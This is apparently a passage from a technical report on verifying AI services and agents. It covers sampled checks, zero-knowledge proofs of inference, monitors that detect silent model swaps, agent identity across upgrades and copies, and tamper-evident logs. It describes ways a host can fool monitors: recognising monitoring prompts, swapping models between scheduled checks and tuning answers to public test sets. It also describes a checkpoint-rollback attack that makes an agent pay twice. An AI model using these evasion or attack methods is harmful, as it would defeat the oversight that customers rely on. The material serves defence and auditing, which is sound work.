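A verifier can save computing time by checking a random sample of results. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using this method to train a model with the help of computers that the developers did not control. Each computer sent TOPLOC values with its results, and the paper reports that checking results could be up to 100 times faster than producing them. The developers rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Nobody knew in advance which batches they would check, so cheating on any batch was risky. For example, if they checked one batch in 20 and always recognised a bad one, a penalty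 of more than 20 times what a cheat saved on a batch would make cheating unprofitable on average.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calculates what a verifier can conclude from such a sample. Let ε be the share of an agent's answers that differ from what the declared model would produce. It follows from the earlier formula for partial substitution that, after n successful random checks, the verifier can state with confidence 1 − α that

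ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

If 100 sampled answers all pass the check, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 per cent of all answers are wrong, provided the check detects every wrong answer it is given. If it detects only half of them, the limit rises to about 6 per cent. A sample of 100 would almost certainly miss a reseller that uses a backdoor in one e-mail a year. The pump maker has 30 exchanges a day, so it would do better to check them all.

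How well a check works also depends on the model. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that the least reproducible varied 5.8 times as much as the most reproducible. The more a model varies when run honestly, the more tolerance the verifier must allow, and the more a dishonest host can change without being detected. The study is a single-author preprint from a company that works on such systems, so the ratio needs independent confirmation.

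Zhou also proves that a single agent that nobody can check invalidates the evidence for a whole chain. For example, the purchasing agent might ask a logistics agent for a delivery date and pass the reply to a supplier's agent. If nobody can recompute the logistics agent's reply, the other two agents may have acted on an invented date even if they processed their inputs correctly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

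A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a cryptographic check that requires neither trusted hardware nor recomputation. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that these weights produced the answer from the input. The verifier can check the proof without having the weights, so the method would also work for closed models. The check needs no tolerance for numerical differences, because the proof covers one exactly specified calculation.

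That calculation differs somewhat from the one a normal server performs. Ong and colleagues explain that most such methods require the host to rewrite the model as a circuit of simple arithmetic steps. This limits which functions the model can use, reduces its quality and rules out the fast software that hosts normally run.

The main obstacle is how long a proof takes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system from 2025 that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model by current standards. At that rate, the proof for a 300-token e-mail would take about nine days.

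Ong and colleagues also cite *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), which took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. They multiply both figures by 2,000 tokens to get 23 days for committing and 18 for proving. This probably overstates the time needed, since the host has to commit to the weights only once and could prove a single pass over the finished text. Ong and colleagues also describe the 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof. However, *zkLLM* reports that generating a proof takes less than 15 minutes, which supports Karvonen and colleagues' reading of the figure as proving time.

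Even on the more favourable reading, the host would need over 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model far smaller than those that run most agents. The hardware in KNOX signs its report in about 4 milliseconds. A host might accept the longer wait for a single disputed contract, but not for 30 e-mails a day if it charges ordinary API prices.

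## Detecting a change in a running service

The pump maker can learn something useful without its own copy of the model or any help from the host, if it settles for a simpler question. Instead of testing whether a service runs a particular model, it can test whether the service still answers as it did yesterday. Let Q₀ be the distribution of answers when monitoring began and Q_t the distribution on day t. The hypothesis is then

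H₀: Q_t(·|x) = Q₀(·|x) for every question x.

The pump maker needs only a baseline, which is a set of answers it collected earlier from the service itself. It does not need the promised model's distribution P, so the method also works for closed models.

The baseline has to come from a time when the reseller was serving the promised model. If the reseller had already swapped in the cheap model, its answers will keep matching the baseline, and the monitor will raise an alarm only if the reseller switches back. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which describes a monitor for compromised servers, makes this assumption explicitly, and its guarantee covers only deviations that begin after a period in which the server is known to be clean. The pump maker could get a trustworthy baseline by testing the service against a reference model on the day it starts monitoring.

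The pump maker can also miss a gradual change if it compares each day only with the previous one instead of with the original baseline. Suppose the reseller raises the share of requests it sends to a cheaper model by one percentage point a day. Each day differs from the last by only 1 per cent of the full gap between the models, which is too small for any practical test to detect. After 50 days, half the answers come from the cheaper model, and a comparison with the original baseline has a good chance of detecting the change.

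### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return log probabilities, which reveal a change much sooner than the text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a monitor that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The service returns the token together with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. Rounding differences make these values vary slightly between identical requests, so the monitor averages them over several. If ā_i is the average log probability of token i in the earlier sample and b̄_i its average in the later one, the statistic is

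S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|,

summed over the n tokens that appear in either sample. If a response omits one of these tokens, the monitor fills in the lowest value from that response. A permutation test, like the one in Model Equality Testing, then shows whether chance could explain a value of S this large.

For example, suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.40 yesterday and −0.26, −1.95 and −3.31 today. The differences are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, so S is 0.10. If a value normally varies by about 0.02 between requests, ten requests a day are more than enough to detect this change. The most visible effect in the text would be that the most likely token appears 77 per cent of the time instead of 82. The pump maker would need about 1,550 answers from each day to detect that with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of missing the change.

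To find out how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 altered versions of a model. The alterations include further training on between 1 and 512 conversations, deleting some of the weights, and adding random noise to the weights. They used the benchmark to compare three methods on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a method's statistic is higher for a randomly chosen altered model than for an unaltered one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

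| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The uncertainty ranges for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but the difference in cost is very large. Log-probability tracking could often detect training on a single conversation. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. TinyChange contains no quantised copies, so these scores don't measure how well the methods would catch a reseller that rounds the weights.

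Most services don't return the log probabilities that the method needs. Of 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered a test request, only 164 (23 per cent) returned them. A provider can also block the method without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so the one-token request stopped working there, although OpenAI's own API still accepted it.

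### Inputs on the border between two answers

For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method called B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. A border input is a prompt for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. If the leading token's raw score exceeds the other's by d, and no other token is close, the software picks it with probability

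p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is the temperature. Because the software divides the gap by T, a low temperature magnifies a small change in d. The table shows what happens if a slight alteration of the model raises the gap by 0.05.

| Gap between the two scores | Leading token at T = 1 | Leading token at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.05 (border input) | from 50.0 to 51.2 per cent | from 50.0 to 99.3 per cent |
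| From 2 to 2.05 (ordinary input) | from 88.1 to 88.6 per cent | 100 per cent both times |

At the low temperature, a few answers to the border input will reveal the change, while the answer to the ordinary input stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues proved this in general for small changes to the weights. As the temperature T approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test grows without limit if two tokens are tied for most likely, and shrinks to zero if one token leads.

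Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers store scores with limited precision, and small variations on the server can change which answer wins a near-tie. To find border inputs, the monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three attempts reveal an even tie 75 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for two. A fourth attempt would be worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of all prompts were border inputs. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, the search found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78 per cent).

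In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues measured the total variation distance between three new answers and 50 baseline answers for each of five border inputs, then averaged the five distances. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical answers in a quarter of cases, which puts that input's distance at 0.5. All five inputs would reach 0.5 by chance only about once in 1,000 tests. A simpler test would raise an alarm if a token appeared in the baseline but not in the new answers, or the reverse. Three identical answers on any one input would trigger it, so it would raise a false alarm in 76 per cent of tests of an unchanged model.

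On TinyChange, this time with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year, about thirty times the cost of B3IT. Log-probability tracking is cheaper than B3IT where a service allows it.

Border inputs hardly carry over from one model to another. If a prompt is a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another endpoint are 2.4 times the usual when both serve the same model, but only 1.07 times when they serve different models. After a real change, the pump maker would probably have to search for new border inputs, which costs less than a cent for a typical cheap model.

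### Changes on live services

Lasting changes appear to be fairly common. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour period with the next and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was far above the endpoint's usual level. A value of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If that rate were constant, the pump maker would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one such change in a year.

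Nobody outside the providers knows what caused the 37 changes. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same because their weights are published. When the researchers asked about some early cases, Nebius said it makes changes regularly, but both Nebius and Lambda declined to give details. xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. That is 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, although with so few events the true rate could be as low as one. Together AI, a hosting firm, confirmed one of the changes in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who kept using the old name would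 not have known about the switch unless they read the changelog.

A third monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), sent 800 short requests per check and compared the answers with a baseline. In November 2025, it raised an alarm on nearly every check of the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at DeepInfra, but on none at Moonshot, the model's developer. The monitor also correctly detected a change at a third host, Parasail, but Parasail had not replaced the model. The company confirmed in December that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

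### Variation under a fixed name

Ordinary operations can change a service so often that its name no longer identifies one system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a name referentially stable if it refers to the same configuration for as long as somebody relies on it. They tested this using the system fingerprint, a label OpenAI attached to answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names and collected 11,600 fingerprints for each name.

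Even model names with a fixed release date returned many labels. The most stable, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37, and the most common of these accounted for only 18.8 per cent of its answers. If the pump maker had picked two of those answers at random, their labels would have differed at least 81 per cent of the time. Another model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, returned 129 labels, so an alarm that went off at every new label would be useless.

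However, the labels are OpenAI's own metadata, and a new label does not prove that the model answers differently. The log-probability monitor found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06. It covered an earlier period and ignored small shifts, but the result suggests that many configuration changes have little effect on the answers. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses API.

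A model's answers can also change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. One component of the bias halved over time while a related component stayed exactly the same, so an overall average could have hidden the change. The paper points out that customers have no setting to keep the software and hardware serving the model constant.

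This variation causes alarms in a monitor that larger samples cannot prevent. If a host moves a model to different chips, the output distribution may shift slightly, and collecting more answers makes that shift easier to detect. The pump maker has to decide how large a change matters and set the threshold above the service's normal variation. To measure that variation, it should collect the baseline at different hours and on several days, then compare parts of the baseline with one another.

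Results are hard to interpret without a dedicated comparison of the official service with itself. When Wu and colleagues retested resellers, seven flags appeared or disappeared, but the official GPT-6 Astra's own score had also ranged from 95.2 to 99.2 per cent between collections. Because they had not made that comparison, they could not tell how many flags would have changed anyway. A tolerant threshold, however, can let a reseller whose service always fluctuates hide a small substitution in the fluctuations.

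### False alarms in repeated tests

Repeated testing produces false alarms even when nothing has changed. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and one test a day, the pump maker should expect

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18

false alarms a year. It has a 79 per cent chance of at least one in the first 30 days. If the service really changes 0.86 times a year and the monitor catches every change, about 95 per cent of all alarms will still be false. The IT department would soon stop reading them.

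A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires moderately more answers. To average one false alarm a year, the pump maker needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 365 per test, or 0.27 per cent. For a test that measures an average, keeping the same power takes about 1.8 times as many answers per day, or about 2.4 times as many for one false alarm in ten years. The pump maker could also repeat the test with new questions after each alarm and act only if both tests fail. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the two tests' errors are independent, this leaves about one false alarm a year.

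Testing after every answer increases false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined systems in which one language model grades another's work. In runs without any change, an ordinary 5 per cent test applied after each observation raised a false alarm 67 per cent of the time on one dataset and 75 per cent on another. An anytime-valid test, which controls the error rate however often someone checks the result, raised one in about 3 per cent of such runs.

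Such a test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each test by a factor that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. One suitable factor is 1/(2√p), where p is the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it the same, and one of 1 halves it. If nothing ever changes, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so the 5 per cent false-alarm limit covers the whole monitoring period, not just one day. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would bring the stake to 25 and raise the alarm. The calculation requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier tests showed. If the pump maker reuses one small baseline sample, an unlucky sample can distort all the tests in the same direction.

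The price of fewer false alarms is a longer delay. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in general as choosing an alarm time

τ = the first t at which W_t > b,

where W_t is the evidence accumulated so far and b the threshold. Raising b reduces false alarms but postpones real ones. Leshin and colleagues, who accumulate evidence in a similar way, detected a new model family, a new version and 8-bit weights at the next hourly check. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks. Their monitor then adopts the latest answers as its new baseline. The pump maker should investigate before doing so, because otherwise a swapped model becomes the new standard after a single alarm.

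### The gap between check and use

A service that passes a check at nine in the morning could change before the agent places its largest order at three. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Attestation at start-up leaves a similar gap if someone can alter the program while it is running.

Suppose the reseller uses a cheaper model for two hours and the pump maker checks once that day at a random time. The chance that the check falls within those two hours is

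2 / 24 = 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

The chance of catching the swap is lower still if the test sometimes misses a different model. If the reseller repeats the swap every day, the chance that at least one check has fallen during a swap reaches 95 per cent after 35 days. A check at nine every morning would never catch a swap that always happens at night.

More frequent checks are more likely to catch a swap, but their timing also matters. The table gives the chance that at least one of 12 checks a day falls within a swap lasting about two hours.

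| Schedule | Reseller unaware of the schedule | Reseller that knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly every two hours | 100 per cent | 0, if it swaps just after one check and back just before the next |
| One random moment in each two-hour slot | 83 per cent on average | 75 per cent |
| Twelve independent random moments | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |

Running one check at a random moment in each time slot is the best compromise against a reseller that may have worked out the schedule. Choosing the time of each check independently at random works less well, because the checks sometimes cluster and leave long gaps.

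A monitor that averages over a long period can miss a short swap even if it takes samples during the swap. The log-probability study compared blocks of 24 hourly values, so a two-hour swap would have affected only two values and moved the average by a twelfth of the full difference. To exceed the threshold of 1.0, the log probabilities during the swap would have had to shift by more than 12 on average, a change in probability by a factor of about 160,000. The B3IT study counted only changes that lasted four days. Both sets of live results therefore leave out brief substitutions, such as switching to a cheaper model at peak hours.

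The gap also exists between hosts. If a reseller chooses a host separately for each request, the check may reach an honest host while the order goes to a dishonest one. The pump maker can reduce this risk by restricting its requests to one host. For a large order, the harness could also run a check just before and just after the model writes the e-mail, and send the e-mail only if both checks pass. To evade them, a reseller would have to swap the model for that one request.

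### Services that recognise the monitoring prompts

A reseller that recognises the monitoring prompts can do this, as Miao and colleagues warn of audits in general. An hourly request for one token in reply to "x" is easy to spot. The reseller could answer it without running any model, by storing the old log probabilities and adding a little noise. For a border input, it could store the two tied tokens and return one at random.

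Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of log-probability tracking but argue that such tricks could cause inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught using them would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The reputational argument is stronger for a large provider than for an anonymous reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider that tunes a new configuration to reproduce the old answers to the questions it expects. A check cannot detect this change if the provider has optimised against the questions it uses. They therefore propose two sets of questions. Anyone can use the public set to repeat a check, while the auditor keeps the private set secret and replaces its questions over time. If the public answers stay the same and the private ones change, the provider has probably adapted to the public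 set. The auditor should also vary its accounts, internet addresses and timing, so that the provider cannot recognise the private questions by their sender.

The private questions need a baseline from before the change, so the pump maker can't invent new ones once it becomes suspicious. It has to ask every question several times at the start, then save most of them for later checks. Its own archive is a good source of questions, since a supplier's old e-mail about bearing prices looks like any other request.

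## Whether it is still the same agent after a restart, copy or upgrade

A monitor that checks a service for changes will also raise an alarm when the pump maker replaces the model on purpose. Suppose the IT department moves the purchasing agent to a newer model, another hosting firm and a new harness over a weekend. On Monday, the bearing supplier gets an e-mail from a system that shares none of these parts with the one that negotiated its annual contract. If all three can legitimately change, the supplier is dealing with the same agent only if something else stays the same.

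### Identity, memory and body

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose an account they call RIPA, which defines the lasting part of an agent at time t as

P_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t).

I_t is the identity, a file with the agent's name, values and relationships. M_t is the memory, including unfinished work. B_t is the body, a numbered version of the agent's own code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the host, the program that runs the model, e-mail addresses and chat accounts are replaceable. This means that only part of the harness is replaceable. The pump maker can exchange a general program such as Codex for another, but its own code with the buying rules belongs to the body.

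The three parts may change too, as long as each version descends from the last by a recorded and authorised step. RIPA sets six conditions, called continuity invariants, for a valid move to a new model, host or harness:

| Invariant | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity and lineage | The successor keeps the installed identity and a traceable line of descent |
| Memory | Memory and unfinished work continue from the recorded version, without a silent reset |
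| Body | The same version of the agent's code runs after the move, unless somebody approves a code change separately |
| Authority | At most one running copy may act for the agent |
| Capability | Abilities lost or gained in the new environment are visible and do not count as changes of identity |
| Self-description | The name of the model, program or host does not replace the agent's own name |

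A human custodian authorises the successor, unless the custodian has deliberately delegated that power. The agent may help save and check its own state. In the pump maker's case, the head of IT would first stop the old copy from taking on new work and raise the agent's authority number, or epoch, from 7 to 8. The order system would reject anything from epoch 7. The IT department would save the state, check its hashes, connect the new model and load the identity and memory. The new copy would start work only after a final check.

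Zhao and Zhao moved an established instance of Enoch, their open-source agent, from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and finally from the chat service Slack to Telegram. The hashes of its identity and memory stayed the same, as did its record of 22 earlier tasks. In a second study, five agents each moved from Codex to another assistant, Muse, and back while working on a small calculation. All five finished on the first attempt, as did five controls that did not move.

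These tests show that the procedure can preserve an agent's records, but they provide little evidence about harder work, because the calculations were simple and a human operator mediated the exchanges with Muse. The authority rule also binds only programs that check the epoch. A malicious copy with a working e-mail password could still write to suppliers, who don't know about epoch 8. To stop it, the pump maker would have to cancel the password or give suppliers a way to check the epoch.

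### Whether a new model means a new agent

On the RIPA account, Monday's agent is the same agent with a new model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reach a different result because they ask which part of a language model, if any, we should regard as a mind. They argue for the "virtual instance", which is one model running in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The virtual instance ends if a different model takes over halfway through, even though the conversation continues.

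Their argument rests on how models process text. For every token, a model computes and stores lists of numbers that it draws on when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after token 101 draws on

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

such links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, to 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin regard these links as something like psychological connections. A new model inherits none of them and has to start again from the text.

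Two other views compete with this one. The philosopher David Chalmers identifies the individual with the whole thread of a conversation, in which one virtual instance takes over the context from another, so the individual survives a change of model. Jonathan Birch thinks that even consecutive steps of the same model are too weakly connected to form a lasting individual, because only the transcript and the weights link them. The 64,000 links are meant to answer Birch, but he could reply that the model computes them all from the transcript and the weights, so they add no information.

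Beckmann and Butlin also consider a broader individual that covers every conversation in which one model takes on the same persona. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise AI characters, Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary and do not claim to have settled the question. The paper also describes an account that treats AI systems as artefacts, which stay the same as long as people can trust them equally for the same purposes.

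Identifying the mind with the virtual instance is of little use to the bearing supplier, because the pump maker would then have had a different candidate mind for every e-mail thread, even without an upgrade. The annual contract binds the pump maker, and the supplier wants to know which system may act for the pump maker. That depends on authorisation, which RIPA covers but a theory of minds does not. Beckmann and Butlin's question would matter more to someone asking whether switching off the old model could harm anyone.

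### Two copies with one memory

Suppose a technician copies the agent's files to a second server and starts both copies. Each has the same name, memories and remaining budget of 50,000 euros. If neither has information about the other, they can spend 100,000 euros between them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a human version of this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A surgeon transplants each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories. If each were identical to the original person, they would be identical to each other, but they are two people. Parfit concluded that survival does not depend on identity, since what matters about survival could hold for both patients.

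When an agent is copied, both copies descend from the same state, so questions about the past cannot distinguish them. A company can avoid deciding which one is the same agent as before by deciding which one has authority. The pump maker, for example, can name one as the sole copy authorised to spend the budget. According to Zhao and Zhao, the other may run as a declared replica with coordinated powers or become an independent agent with its own identity. They leave open how two copies should merge their memories after working apart.

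### Replacing one part at a time

The IT department could also replace the model in January, the host in March, the harness in May and the buying rules in July, and rewrite the identity file in September. No original part of the agent would remain. RIPA still treats it as the same agent if somebody with the right authority approved and recorded every change.

A definition based on behaviour has more trouble here. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, counts two states of an agent as continuous if

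D_KL(B_t ‖ B_t′) < ε,

where B_t is the distribution of its answers at time t. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), which measures the gap between two distributions P and Q. Take ε = 0.02, and suppose the agent accepts a certain price rise half the time. Each of eight upgrades raises this probability by five percentage points, until it reaches 90 per cent. No single upgrade produces a divergence above 0.013, so the agent passes every time. The divergence between the first version and the last is 0.51, about 25 times the limit. The definition therefore makes each version continuous with the next but the first not continuous with the last.

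He and Yu (2026) prove in *The Cognitive Continuity Test* that checking each step is enough to show that a relation holds from the first state to the last, provided the relation is transitive. A relation is transitive if it holds from A to C whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C. "Keeps all earlier entries in the history" is transitive, but "behaves almost the same" is not. The proof does not protect against rules that weaken gradually. If one authorised step removes the need for a buyer's approval above 20,000 euros, later steps can be valid under the weaker rule.

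People who work with the agent may judge by other signs. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) suggests that users weigh appearance, typical behaviour and shared history, and reach a judgement somewhere between "the same" and "not the same". The theory concerns long-term relationships with robots, and Ru presents it as conjectures to be tested. A buyer at the pump maker could likewise feel that they are working with a new colleague after a properly authorised upgrade.

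### The "Paul" study

An ordinary restart can change how an agent behaves even when every file survives. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised version of OpenClaw, answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also said it could not reach its user on Discord, the chat service they were using at the time. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the cause in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*.

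The agent lost its persona because the harness added the persona instructions to the system prompt when it started a session but left them out when it resumed one. In one recorded session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second, while the conversation history remained complete. The first hypothesis was that the persona had been displaced by too many automatic exchanges from the "heartbeat", a scheduled message that regularly prompted the agent to check for tasks. Fraile Navarro tried to reproduce this 46 times, including with an exact replay of the incident, and found no failure.

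The main experiment compared 40 sessions that had this fault with 20 controls that received the persona instructions on every turn. Each session got the original greeting after one to 15 heartbeats. A session failed if the agent answered with the heartbeat's acknowledgement code, did not recognise the chat channel or treated Paul as a third party. Of the 40 faulty sessions, 37 failed, while none of the controls did. One heartbeat was enough to cause a failure, and more heartbeats did not raise the failure rate.

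Removing the instructions did not always have this effect. The agent did not treat Paul as somebody else in any of the 20 sessions where a person had talked with it at length before the first faulty turn and no heartbeat came in between. Restoring the instructions brought the persona back in ten out of ten sessions.

The results on recovery matter more to anyone who judges an agent by its messages. In the original incident, the agent began to behave normally again after the user contradicted it. The same reply worked in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro ran further sessions and asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 still answered as Paul, and most of the others called themselves Claude. All 17 controls answered as Paul.

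These last figures come from a secondary coding scheme. The original categories did not make clear how to count an answer that named both Paul and the underlying model, and the coders disagreed, so Fraile Navarro added a scheme based on which of the two the agent presents as "I". The original scheme gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the conclusion does not depend on the change. But all the experiments used one model in one type of harness, and other models may maintain a persona more or less strongly. What an agent calls itself is also not evidence that it is conscious.

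OpenClaw now sends the persona instructions on every turn by default. If the purchasing agent had the same fault, it could lose its 20,000-euro limit along with its name whenever the harness resumed a session. Its e-mails could still look normal because the history would be intact. A hash of the identity file on disk would not reveal this, since the file would be unchanged. The harness would need to record a hash of the system prompt it actually sends with each request.

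### A faithful persona and a valid key

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) presents PAI-Bench, which measures how well an agent keeps to an assigned identity. The benchmark gives the agent a written identity and tests it with 32 questions and tasks. Three GPT-5.6 models were tested with 16 invented identities, producing 1,536 answers. Each identity included the name of the agent's direct predecessor. All 48 answers to a question asking only for that name contained it, but only one of 48 did when the agents had to describe themselves and where they came from in four sentences. A supplier who asked only for the description might wrongly conclude that the agent had lost the information about its past.

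The score also depends on the grader. On one half of the answers, Claude Opus 5 gave scores that averaged 12.5 percentage points lower than those GPT-6 Astra gave the same texts. A company that changes its grader between two tests could mistake the difference for a change in the agent.

Zhao and Zhao state that PAI-Bench does not test cryptographic identity. The two kinds of check can disagree in both directions:

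| | Holds the valid key | Does not hold the key |
|---|---|---|
| Persona matches | The purchasing agent on a normal day | The contractor's imitation |
| Persona does not match | The purchasing agent after it resumes without its instructions | A stranger |

Menon's "identity hash" is a behavioural check, despite its name. It condenses an agent's answers to a set of test questions into a short code and raises an alarm if too many digits differ from the original. The contractor's imitation would pass if it answered the test questions as the real agent does.

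He and Yu prove that this problem affects any test that looks only at an agent's state. Let c₊ and c₋ be two claims to be the successor, with exactly the same memory and identity files X, of which only c₊ has authorisation. A test T that receives only X has the same input both times, so

Pr(T accepts c₊) = Pr(T accepts c₋).

A test that always rejects the impostor must therefore also reject the rightful successor. To tell them apart, the verifier needs something outside the agent's state, such as a signature from someone authorized to appoint a successor.

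In He and Yu's artificial test cases, a comparison of old and new states accepted 60 per cent of the invalid successions and rejected 21 per cent of the valid ones. A check of signatures and descent alone accepted 80 per cent of the invalid ones, because it did not cover what the changes did or who could approve them. Their complete checker classified all 576 cases correctly. They generated the cases from the same rules that the checker applies, so they claim only what this result shows, that the program follows its specification.

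### A history that reveals changes

An agent's records can prove its descent only if nobody can quietly rewrite them. A hash chain like the TPM's register helps with this:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ event_i).

Suppose the purchasing agent's log starts with h₀ = 0 and contains three events:

- h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ "Buyer approves one purchase of bearings for 18,000 euros")
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ "Agent orders the bearings")
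- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ "Supplier confirms the order")

The signing service signs each hash together with its number. If someone later changes 18,000 to 28,000 in the first entry, h₁ changes, and so do h₂ and h₃, so the three signatures no longer match. An attacker without access to the signing service can't create valid replacements.

Now suppose the attacker deletes the last two events and leaves the first unchanged. The first event still has h₁ and its genuine signature, so every check succeeds. The agent finds an approval that appears unused and orders the bearings again. This is a rollback, in which a system returns to an older valid state.

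In a fork, two copies of the agent both continue the history from h₁. One orders from the bearing supplier and the other orders from a competitor. The signing service signs a second entry for each, h₂ and h₂′. Each history is valid on its own, so neither supplier can see that the same approval was used for two orders.

A monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that programs can increase but never reduce, helps against rollback. The agent raises it with every log entry. If the counter is at 3 but the log on disk ends at entry 1, the harness refuses to start. A crash between raising the counter and saving the entry would also cause a mismatch, so honest operators need a way to recover. Memoir, a 2011 system cited by He and Yu, keeps a protected summary of past requests and replays them after a crash. It relies on programs that give the same result every time. A language model may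 not, so the harness would have to reuse the recorded answers instead of running the model again.

The counter cannot prevent a fork if the second copy runs on a machine with its own counter and can use the same key. Someone outside has to compare the histories to detect it. If the bearing supplier holds a signed h₂ and the competitor holds a signed h₂′ with the same number, the two signatures together prove the fork. SUNDR, a storage system from 2004, uses this principle to let users detect when an untrusted server has shown them different histories, if they communicate with each other.

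That proviso can be hard to meet. Suppose a dishonest operator shows a false history to one of its ten suppliers. If two suppliers picked at random compare their latest hashes, there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them is the deceived supplier, so a 95 per cent chance of discovery requires 14 such comparisons. If all ten suppliers instead send every hash to one independent witness, the first conflicting pair exposes the fork. The witness needs only the hashes, so it learns nothing about prices.

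### Rollback through a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks let operators return an agent to a saved checkpoint after a fault. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes traditional checkpoint research as focused on whether a program can return to a consistent state. That is not enough for agents, because restoring a checkpoint does not undo payments and e-mails. Here the agent itself returns to an older state and repeats its work, whereas in the replay attacks on tool results, an old result reached a new task.

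*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers 500 dollars to Bob. The agent invents a reference number, and the bank pays. Bob also controls a service that the agent uses to confirm receipts, and he makes it send a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The framework then restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the payment as a separate transfer and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

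Ordinary software restored from a checkpoint would usually send the same request again, and the bank would recognise the duplicate. A language model may word the request slightly differently, so the bank may not recognise it. Zheng and colleagues tested this attack with Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint led to a double payment, and none of the ten trials without one did.

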